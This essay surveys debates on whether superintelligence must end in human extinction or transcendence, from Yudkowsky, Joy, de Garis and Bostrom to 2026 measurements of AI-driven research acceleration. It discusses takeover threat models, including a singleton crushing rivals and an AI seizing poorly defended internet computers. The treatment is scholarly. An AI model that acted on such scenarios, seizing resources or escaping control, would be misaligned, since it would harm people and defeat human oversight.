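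The deadline had weak support. Yudkowsky started from a 1995 magazine article in which Drexler predicted nanotechnology by 2015, and adjusted the date using other experts' guesses and more recent news. He admitted that he had difficulty visualising how the world would descend into chaos, or how long each stage of the technology would take. He was also inconsistent about how bad the war would be. He wrote that, without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world, but a few paragraphs later he expected most of the Earth's population to become casualties and saw a "significant probability" that humanity would be wiped out. A war that killed most people but left some alive would be one of his partial failures. No such weapons had appeared by the end of 2010.

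### What the middle is worth

In an appendix on choosing between futures, Yudkowsky was more careful. He described "navigation", the skill of altering the future, as a matter of "better" and "worse" rather than "good" and "bad". For each available action, a navigator multiplies the probability of each future by its value and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a singularity. Another has a 20 per cent chance of leading to war and a 45 per cent chance of leading to a singularity.

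He did not finish the calculation. The first action leaves a 20 per cent chance of neither a war nor a singularity, and the second leaves a 35 per cent chance. If a singularity has a value of 1, war a value of 0 and the remaining futures a value of *r*, the first action is worth 0.5 + 0.2*r* and the second 0.45 + 0.35*r*. The first is therefore better only if *r* is less than one third. Someone who ignores the remaining futures will choose the first action, which is a mistake if *r* is more than one third.

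Yudkowsky thought the middle would not last because life as we know it is "meta-unstable" and "ends either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". If so, *r* is just the chance that a world with neither outcome so far will eventually reach a singularity. The two-outcome view is then a claim about how history ends, and it allows for almost anything before that. Yudkowsky considered a nuclear war that would set civilisation back by ten or fifty years, and suggested storing knowledge of AI in Australia, or in a time capsule that could last through a thousand-year dark age. He also wanted engineers to design space stations in advance, so that part of the species could survive if nanotechnology came first.

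Yudkowsky was confident that if intelligence survived anywhere in the solar system, somebody would sooner or later build an AI. But if survivors nearly always reach a singularity in the end, *r* is close to 1, and the action with the lower risk of war is better, even though it makes an early singularity less likely. He could reply that survivors would still have to get past nanotechnology, which might make *r* low. The argument for hurrying then depends on how likely a nanotechnological war is to kill everyone, which he found hard to picture.

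He wanted as many people as possible working on AI. He proposed to write the core software as an open-source project and start an industry around it, so that private companies would do much of the remaining work. He expected opposition, and wrote that Singularitarians should be ready to fight regulation of AI or evade it, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start. He wrote of the kind of singularity humanity gets, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." In weighing haste against delay, he thought the yearly danger from other technologies was high, and gave almost no weight to what another year's work on the machine's aims might add. He began to turn towards safety in 2001, although in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls how reluctant he was to lose momentum.

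Brin, who later distinguished the positive singularity from the negative one, also argued that humanity had little choice. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's ideas, he called a singularity highly likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, and that everyone was doomed without a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom. Taken literally, this is a reason to want a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. Brin did offer some evidence that people were growing wiser, writing that those in Western countries had never been better educated or wiser. He also ruled out the grim high-tech societies of cyberpunk fiction because he thought a world with powerful technology and no accountability could not sustain itself. He may have been right, but an unsustainable society can last for several generations,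 and might reasonably count as a third outcome for the people living in it.

### Joy's call to stop

Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and grew uneasy as he read a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In an April 2000 essay in *Wired*, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because their products can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, while a small group might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He expected computers to be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, he doubted that anyone would get such robots right.

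Joy thought the merger that Kurzweil looked forward to would be another way of losing humanity. He doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human. When he raised his worries with Danny Hillis, a friend who designed supercomputers, Hillis offered a third view, that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Joy then considered how humanity might protect itself. It could move into space, but that would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who went. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act like an immune system, protecting the biosphere from dangerous replicators. Joy replied that the shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere. The option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant that people would have to stop developing the most dangerous technologies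 and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Such weapons are very hard to invent but easy to copy, so the country was safer if nobody developed them, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other nations. The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme. Joy admitted that verification would be harder for technologies with so many commercial uses. He thought it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to report their colleagues. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply by the futurist philosopher Max More, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

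Joy and Yudkowsky both feared nanotechnology but gave opposite advice within a few months of each other. They disagreed about whether everyone could be persuaded or forced to stop developing it. One of Yudkowsky's rules of navigation was to assume that in any large group, at least one person will do the thing you are worried about. On that assumption, if one person is enough to cause a disaster, a ban only delays it, and the best hope is to have a superintelligence ready first. Joy believed that treaties and professional ethics could hold people back. They also disagreed about AI itself, since Joy listed Yudkowsky's remedy among the things that might replace the human species. Neither one's advice would reassure someone who thinks that bans usually fail and that AI is also likely to kill everyone.

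Joy also considered outcomes between transcendence and extinction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of survival. The two estimates are compatible, since Leslie's allows a chance of survival of up to 70 per cent, but Joy complained that neither included the "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction". He found one such outcome in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Kurzweil had quoted in his book. Kaczynski imagined a small elite that controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. If this elite is kind, it keeps the rest of humanity healthy, occupied and about as free as domestic animals. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane, but saw some merit in his reasoning.

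### De Garis's war

Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial brains in Japan and later in China, predicted that people who wanted to build superhuman machines would fight people who wanted to stop them. He called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and had been writing about the moral dilemma they posed since *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he finished in May 1989. *The Artilect War*, a short paper based on his 2005 book of the same name, divides humanity into three camps. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and feel something like religious awe at the prospect. "Terrans" want to prevent it, because an artilect might come to regard people as pests. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding components to their brains, but de Garis predicted that Terrans would see little difference between them and the machines.

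According to de Garis, the Terrans have to attack before the artilects exist, since afterwards they would certainly lose. They will reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking billions of lives. The Cosmists will see this coming and arm themselves. He expected the war late in the twenty-first century, with billions dead. It can start without any superhuman machine, as long as people believe that such machines might turn out to be gods or exterminators and that there is little time left to choose.

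De Garis estimated the number of deaths by extending a curve through past wars. He counted 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The toll rose fifty to a hundred times in about 130 years, and a similar rise by the 2070s would bring it to several billion. But three wars are very few to extrapolate from, and there has been no war on the scale of the Second World War since 1945. His hardware forecast had a similar weakness. He extended Moore's law to predict that computers would store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, a density they did not reach, and concluded that a handheld device could eventually process information a trillion trillion times faster than a brain.

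The conflict might also end in other ways. De Garis mentioned that artilects might leave the planet and ignore people, although he thought the Terrans would have to prepare for worse. In a mailing-list message titled *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Hal Finney (1997) understood him to mean that the Cosmists would escape into space and leave the Earth to the Terrans. Finney compared this with Moravec's forecast, in which machines in space leave the Earth alone for a time. Even if the war happened as de Garis described it, billions of deaths would not necessarily mean extinction, so his most confident prediction is of an outcome between transcendence and extinction.

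De Garis admitted that he was torn. While warning of the war, he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 small neural networks. At the end of his talks he usually asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. The vote was always fairly close, between 60–40 in favour and 60–40 against, and he concluded that such an even split would make the war more bitter. But he only let people answer yes or no, so anyone who wanted to build the machines more slowly, or to stop at useful but not godlike ones, had to vote with one side or the other.

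## What must be assumed for extinction and transcendence to be the only outcomes?

Joy and Yudkowsky both described futures that fall between extinction and transcendence, and some people might survive even de Garis's war. A forecaster who wants to rule out everything in between has to assume a good deal. None of the early writers listed the assumptions together, but these five would be enough:

1. Superhuman intelligence will come, and nobody can prevent it.
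2. The change will be sudden.
3. One agent, or one set of values, will then control events.
4. Those values will be either compatible with human flourishing or fatal to humanity.
5. Nobody will be able to reverse the result.

The conclusion follows if the fourth premise is strong enough. Suppose superhuman intelligence arrives whatever anyone does, and one set of values then decides what happens. If those values can be of only two kinds, only two kinds of future are possible, and humanity cannot change the one it gets. But values that let people go on living much as they do now are compatible with human flourishing and do not produce transcendence. Humanity will either die out or survive, but for survival to imply transcendence, the fourth premise has to mean that any controller that spares people will also take them beyond their present limits, which is far from obvious.

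The other four premises already determine the final outcome, so the premise of sudden change is not strictly necessary. But it makes a single controller more plausible, because a machine that gets ahead overnight leaves its rivals no time to catch up. It also rules out a long period of adjustment before the final outcome.

Someone who is fairly confident in each premise should be less confident in the whole argument. If they give each of the five premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, they should give all five together only a 59 per cent chance. The two-outcome view might still be true if a premise failed, but it would need other support.

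In 1998 the futurist Mitchell Porter suggested looking for neglected futures by listing the assumptions that distinguish singularity scenarios and making each one an axis of a grid. The empty cells would show which kinds of scenario nobody had developed. Five true-or-false premises give 32 cells, and the two-outcome view occupies one of them. Some of the others are contradictory, since a machine that is never built cannot control anything, but many are coherent.

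Porter was taking part in a symposium on Vinge's 1993 essay. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. He also invited Good, Moravec and Drexler, who did not contribute. Vinge answered the comments, and in September anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists. Most of the thirteen considered themselves sympathetic to technology, but they still found fault with nearly every premise.

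### Removing the premises one at a time

Without the first premise, humanity might prevent superhuman intelligence or fail to build it. Brin's comment listed one such outcome alongside a singularity and self-destruction: a retreat into a more traditional society that discourages the kind of exploration that could lead to either. Vinge replied that such a world would probably have its ups and downs, including fallen civilisations, and that he found the prospect of 10,000 years of legacy software almost as intimidating as anything else under discussion.

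Vinge was confident that nobody could prevent a singularity if one was possible, but he was much less confident that one was possible. He argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any ban. When he ranked the possibilities during the mailing-list discussion, he put a future with no singularity second, behind a very hard takeoff. He thought programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large systems.

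In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) considered obstacles to a singularity that the philosopher David Chalmers had listed, including disasters, active prevention and disinclination. Hutter agreed with Chalmers that disinclination, in which people could build the machines but choose not to, was the most likely of these to stop a singularity, though still not very likely. It would avoid the difficulty of enforcing a ban, but everyone able to build the machines would have to make the same choice. Hutter also suggested that a singularity might already be unavoidable, because he thought resisting technology and market forces was politically very difficult, though not impossible.

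Yudkowsky's comment had none of this caution. He wrote that every intelligent race in the cosmos, including humanity, goes through a singularity unless it destroys itself first, although he had no other races to observe. Vinge found the argument attractive and distrusted it for that reason. He pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true.

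If the change is gradual, people and institutions have time to adjust. More, who later replied to Joy, argued that a singularity requires human-level AI to lead to superintelligence almost at once, and superintelligence then to transform the world within weeks at most. He doubted both steps, especially the second, because a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity improved much. He therefore expected a surge rather than a singularity, unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics were already available when superintelligence arrived.

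Vinge still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose theory Eden summarises, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but argues that, on a cosmic scale, the step to superintelligence need not matter more than the earlier emergence of other complex systems. An event that is unremarkable on that scale could still kill every human. A slow transition does not guarantee a moderate outcome either, but it gives people more time to alter the machines, the laws or their own plans. How much more time depends on how fast machines can improve themselves.

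Bostrom later called the situation in the third premise a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In a message that Peter McCluskey quoted in November 1998, Bostrom said that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on transhumanism, the movement to extend human capacities through technology, thought such dominance would be hard to achieve. He commented that a technology would give its owner practically unlimited power only if no other technology could stop it, even through hiding or infiltration. The owner would also have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, able to detect attempts to do so, and willing to use the technology despite the risk of irrational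 counterattacks by desperate opponents. The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from developing them.

Sandberg added that a small group would struggle to get ahead in everything, because advanced projects need specialists from many fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely would be somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. He admitted that he had assumed little about machines that amplify intelligence. These machines are the weak point in his argument, because an AI that could copy itself and learn any field might supply its own specialists.

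If no single power takes control, several kinds of future become possible. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that superintelligent machines might dominate some area of life that people do not occupy, much as humans and bacteria can each be called dominant on Earth. Vinge found this plausible and imagined that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" would be left behind on Earth.

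Hutter's paper shows that much would depend on what the machines do with matter. In what he calls an inward explosion, they make a fixed amount of matter compute more and more efficiently. People outside soon lose the ability to talk to the minds inside, and the process comes to look to them like just another physical phenomenon. In an outward explosion, the machines turn more and more matter into computers. People compete with the machines for resources, lose, and can only flee until the expansion overtakes them. Humanity might survive an inward explosion without being transformed by it. But Hutter observed that computing had so far grown in both ways, with more computers as well as faster ones.

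Rivalry among superhuman minds might also be gentler than rivalry among animals. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his reply, Vinge compared these minds to bacteria, which exchange genes across a very wide range of types, and to business corporations, whose knowledge often survives when they fail. Losers could still contribute to later solutions. He wrote that such a world "need not be one of cold extinction", though he thought it would still be frightening because minds that merged and divided would undermine the idea of a persistent self.

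Competition can also be deadly. Vinge described two states racing to build military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology and, in the final hours, take very large risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". Dropping the third premise therefore allows intermediate futures without making them likely.

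Even if one power does take control, its values may be neither fatal to humanity nor especially good for it. Bostrom notes in the published abstract of his paper that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", and nothing in the definition of a singleton favours the extremes.

A machine might keep everyone safe and comfortable while forbidding any further change. Or it might let humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion, as Bostrom imagined in a message of November 1998. The results could be splendid or mediocre, depending on what people did with their freedom. Defenders of the fourth premise reply that a powerful machine with almost any goal would use up what people need to live. If they are right, values that are merely indifferent to people would also be fatal.

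Extinction is permanent anyway, so the last premise matters only for other outcomes. Without it, a machine could do enormous damage and then break down, or people could regain control of it. Yudkowsky's comment described a mild case. He opposed fixed goals and wanted an AI's goals to rest on reasoning alone, so that if the reasoning went wrong, the goals would collapse, the machine would become inert, and people could try again. A good outcome might also decay if nothing made it permanent.

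A strong enough version of the third premise almost implies irreversibility, because a singleton can by definition defeat any threat to its supremacy, though it could still choose to give up power. Bostrom (2009) kept irreversibility in his definition of an existential disaster, which need not involve superintelligence.

### Can anyone know what lies beyond the singularity?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Someone could defend the first two premises without seeing past this wall, since they mostly concern the approach and arrival of superhuman intelligence. The other three are about who is in control afterwards, what they want, and whether anything can undo the result, so anyone who believes in the wall has to give them up.

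Yudkowsky's comment shows the conflict. He answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He also said he did not know whether singularities "upgrade mortal races, or disassemble us for spare atoms", which reduces the unknowable to two possibilities. He admitted that he could not be sure the singularity would be good, but he was confident enough to say it would be. His reason, that superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to act on it, is a substantial claim about the motives of beings he considered incomprehensible.

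Sandberg had complained that many discussions stop when someone says that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry by appealing to the will of God. He thought it also encouraged people to see the singularity as destiny and feel helpless before it. Hanson repeated the complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for analysing what might come afterwards.

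In his comment, Bostrom separated three claims that people were making under the name "singularity". Verticality is the claim that progress will become extremely fast, superintelligence is the claim that minds far more intelligent than ours will exist, and unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know what follows. He thought the first two could be true and the third false. He pointed out that someone who accepted unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did. This is a serious problem for anyone who believes, as Good did in 1959, that the outcome depends on the aims people give the machines.

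Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because they are a certain distance below us on a scale of intelligence. Humans can use general language and a developed science of minds to describe minds very different from their own. Groups of people also understand things that no individual does. Hanson allowed that the best account of future minds might need new concepts, but saw little reason to think nobody could explain them to us.

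In the open discussion, Finney argued that even insects can predict more about humans than the comparison suggests. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals. Since people sometimes try to catch butterflies, this is a successful prediction at the level of detail that matters to the butterfly. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

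Nielsen pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Physics and computer science also limit what any mind can do. Faster-than-light communication appears to be impossible, and some problems have no efficient solution on any known kind of computer. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could foresee how societies and economies would develop. The physical limits also do not help much in deciding how many outcomes there are, since extinction, transcendence and comfortable stagnation are all physically possible.

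Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He thought the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a human's. A vast unconscious organisation would help it make decisions, so the whole creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He did not rebuke his fans, but he wrote that if the takeoff was soft, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

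Vinge was prepared to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He told the mailing list that this left the form of the posthuman world "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson answered that he had expected a more specific idea, and that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This milder claim is consistent with the view that extinction and transcendence are the only outcomes, but does not support it.

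### Bostrom's tracks

A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict that it will win, because its goal is known. Bostrom's comment applied similar reasoning to the whole future. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, which lets them influence its values. It will have no reason to change its most fundamental values, and its technology will let it reshape the world to suit them. On this view, predicting what the world will look like depends on knowing what the superintelligence's makers will value.

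Bostrom called the result the track hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each plausible value has an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events are on the track to an attractor, they continue until they reach it. Bostrom thought there might be a fairly small number of tracks, one for each value that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. A forecaster could know which track the world was on and still not know what the attractor would look like. For example, it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or what it would be like to live in that world.

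Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, contrasted two hypotheses about advanced civilisations. The convergence thesis holds that they all approach the same final state whatever their starting point, which would mean that people today cannot change the long-run future. The divergent track hypothesis holds that they separate into a small number of groups, each heading for a different state. He illustrated the second hypothesis with a story he called somewhat ludicrous, in which one of two religions arises in every civilisation like ours, with roughly equal probability. That religion uses drugs and implanted electrodes to hold its followers and win converts, and each success makes the next one easier until it controls everything. A world under permanent religious rule would not be extinct, but most people outside the faith would not consider it transcendent either.

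The track hypothesis keeps two of the five premises, namely that one set of values comes to control events, at least within the region its holders colonise, and that nobody can reverse the result. Bostrom suspected there would not be several independent powers, although he allowed for the possibility. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* he gave superintelligence a better than even chance of arriving within forty years, but he did not claim it was unavoidable. The hypothesis did not require a sudden change either, since he thought matter might take its final form gradually. He dropped the division of values into two kinds. If influential people might hold any of six values, there are six tracks, and humanity might do very well on one, tolerably on three and badly on the rest.

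There may be more possible outcomes than Bostrom's tracks suggest. Influential people who disagree could bargain before they build anything, and give the machine a mixture of their values. Two groups might split the available matter 60/40 or in any other proportion, which would produce a continuous range rather than a few separate outcomes. Bostrom's prediction also depends on the machine's makers getting what they intended. He recognised that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values and turn the universe into park benches, but in 1998 he thought this would take a serious mistake.

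The number of outcomes therefore depends partly on how easy that mistake is to make. If makers can reliably give a machine the values they choose, the future could be as varied as human ambitions. If they nearly always fail, most possible futures end in something like the park benches, and people would have a place in hardly any of them. Bostrom did not defend the fourth premise in 1998, but someone sufficiently pessimistic about engineering would have reason to bring it back.

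## Would machine self-improvement be fast enough to leave only two outcomes?

The two-outcome view depends heavily on how fast a machine could improve itself. Engineers often make serious mistakes, but they usually recover because they have time to notice the fault and try again. The makers of a superintelligence with the wrong values might do the same if it took ten years to become dangerous. If it took only a weekend, they would have no second attempt, and rivals would have no time to catch up.

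### A growth equation

In a simple model of self-improvement, a machine has a level of intelligence *I*, and the speed at which it improves depends only on that level:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ

The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *k* sets how strongly each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. This *k* differs from the one in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, which was an average number of further improvements, although 1 is the critical value for both. Suppose *c* is 0.1 per year and *I* starts at 1, so the machine initially improves by 10 per cent a year.

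| *k* | Level at year 5 | Level at year 9 | Level at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite |

The three machines have similar intelligence after five years. But with *k* at 2, the first tenfold gain takes nine years, the second takes less than eleven months and the third takes 33 days. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the equation must fail before year 10 because the machine runs short of energy, chips or useful ideas, though the equation can't be used to predict when.

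The exponent also determines how far rivals fall behind. If *k* is 1, a second machine that follows the same curve one year behind always has about 90 per cent of the leader's intelligence. If *k* is 2, it has only 9 per cent by the time the leader's intelligence reaches 100.

If *k* is above 1, the equation reaches infinity after 1/((*k* − 1)*c*) years, but the change may not be sudden. When *k* is 1.1, this takes 100 years. At year 10 the machine would be at 2.87, compared with 2.72 under ordinary exponential growth, so someone who watched it for a decade could easily miss the difference.

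Better researchers make discoveries faster, but the remaining discoveries tend to be harder, and *k* measures the net effect. If *k* is 2, doubling the machine's intelligence makes it improve four times as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If *k* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *k* is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Intelligence has no natural unit, so the value of *k* depends on the scale chosen. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by applying the test to algorithmic efficiency. If engineers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. In their basic model, the equivalent of *k* has two parts. The first is the effect of past progress on the difficulty of further progress, which has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture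 to semiconductors. The second is the extra research that more capable AI makes possible. If the two add up to more than 1, progress speeds up even without more people or computing power, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration.

### Easy gains and slow experiments

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson described the assumption behind the most explosive version. People assume that when an engineer works on improving itself, each 1 per cent gain in intelligence is as hard as the last. An engineer twice as clever then finishes in half the time, so *k* is 2. Hanson objected that engineers make the easiest improvements first. If each further 1 per cent becomes harder in proportion to the engineer's intelligence, *k* falls to 1, and if it becomes harder faster than that, growth slows down.

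Hanson pointed out that schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so additional years of schooling eventually add less to a student's productivity. He also noted that average IQ scores rose at a steady rate over the twentieth century rather than an accelerating one. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design tasks had become harder too. Hanson also argued that a single improvement in intelligence produces a single jump in output, not a permanently higher rate of growth.

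His examples are good evidence that cleverer designers do not automatically produce an explosion, but people remained part of the process in all of them. A computer that helps an engineer lay out a chip does not increase the number of engineers, whereas a company that has automated the engineer's job can run as many copies of the software as its hardware allows.

More's objections, in the same symposium, apply even to the copies. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves much smarter. A very fast mind would also need the cooperation of slower minds, and it would have to carry out experiments and wait for the results. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

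Slow experiments limit how much faster thinking can speed up research. If thinking takes 70 per cent of a project's time and experiments take the other 30 per cent, making the thinking instantaneous would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. To do better, the researcher has to run experiments faster or learn as much from fewer of them. More did not discuss learning from fewer experiments, and much now depends on whether that is possible.

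### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long series of blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast an AI could improve itself. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret and plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

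The nearest real example of self-improvement Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not even made it unusually productive at improving them. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

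Yudkowsky replied that the key factor was how directly a process's output feeds back into the process. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Inventing the mouse did not change its inventors' brains, but an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the inventing. He also argued that the differences between ape and human brains were modest in evolutionary terms yet gave one species control of the planet, so a few changes can sometimes have an enormous effect.

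Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about where growth would happen. Hanson thought the world economy might one day double in weeks, but he expected many firms to share in the growth because they would copy and buy one another's ideas, and ideas would leak between them. Yudkowsky pointed out that some resources are hard to share. For example, an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

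Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI, because people were the slowest part of his loop and his tools could not replace them. Yudkowsky's example also has a weakness. Human brains took many thousands of generations to give our species its advantage over apes, and they did so with the help of a culture built by many people. That process is closer to Hanson's community of tool builders than to one mind working alone.

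### Chalmers's version

David Chalmers restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that human-level AI will exist before long, that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and that this will soon lead to a superintelligence as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The second step requires a method of building AI that people can keep improving. Having children could not serve as a model for this, because it produces human-level intelligence but having more children does not produce anything smarter. The last step requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

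Each step holds only if there are no obstacles of the kind Chalmers called defeaters. There might be little room for intelligence above the human level, or no way to start improving from there. Returns might also diminish. If the first generation of machines is 10 per cent better than its makers, the second is 5 per cent better than the first, and the improvement keeps halving, the total gain is only about 21 per cent. Other defeaters include disasters and disinclination, which Hutter later discussed.

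Even if accepted in full, Chalmers's argument offers little support for a sudden change. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, so the move from human-level AI to superintelligence could take several decades.

### What researchers have measured

Since 2025, researchers have replaced some of these analogies with data. One important quantity is the return to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effective research effort, progress accelerates by itself when the return is above 1.

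Estimates of the return to research effort fall both above and below 1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. Leading labs have increased their staff two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort grows threefold a year, the return is about 0.4 on the lowest efficiency estimate, 1 on a middle estimate of threefold growth, and 2.1 on the highest.

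The economists also estimated the current strength of the whole loop, in which people still do much of the work. They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggested a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain acceleration in September 2026, but it was getting stronger, and the economists did not rule out that it would soon reach the 15 per cent threshold.

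From August to October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, then examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

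The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons METR gave for the lower figure: earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic said that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster.

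Even an exact figure of two would not determine *k*, because two points on a curve are not enough to establish whether the acceleration compounds. The figure fits both an acceleration that feeds on itself and the single jump that Hanson described. If Anthropic continues at twice its old pace, it will make ten years of progress at the old pace in five years. If the pace doubles again every year, the same progress will take two and a half years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the acceleration compounds and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

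### Choosing experiments

The best evidence on More's objection is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well AI models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

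The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then. In the project where experiments took up 30 per cent of the time, a researcher 2.3 times as efficient as the experts would raise the limit on the speed-up from 3.3 times to about 7.7 times. Slow experiments therefore limit the speed-up less than More supposed, as long as better judgement can keep replacing experiments.

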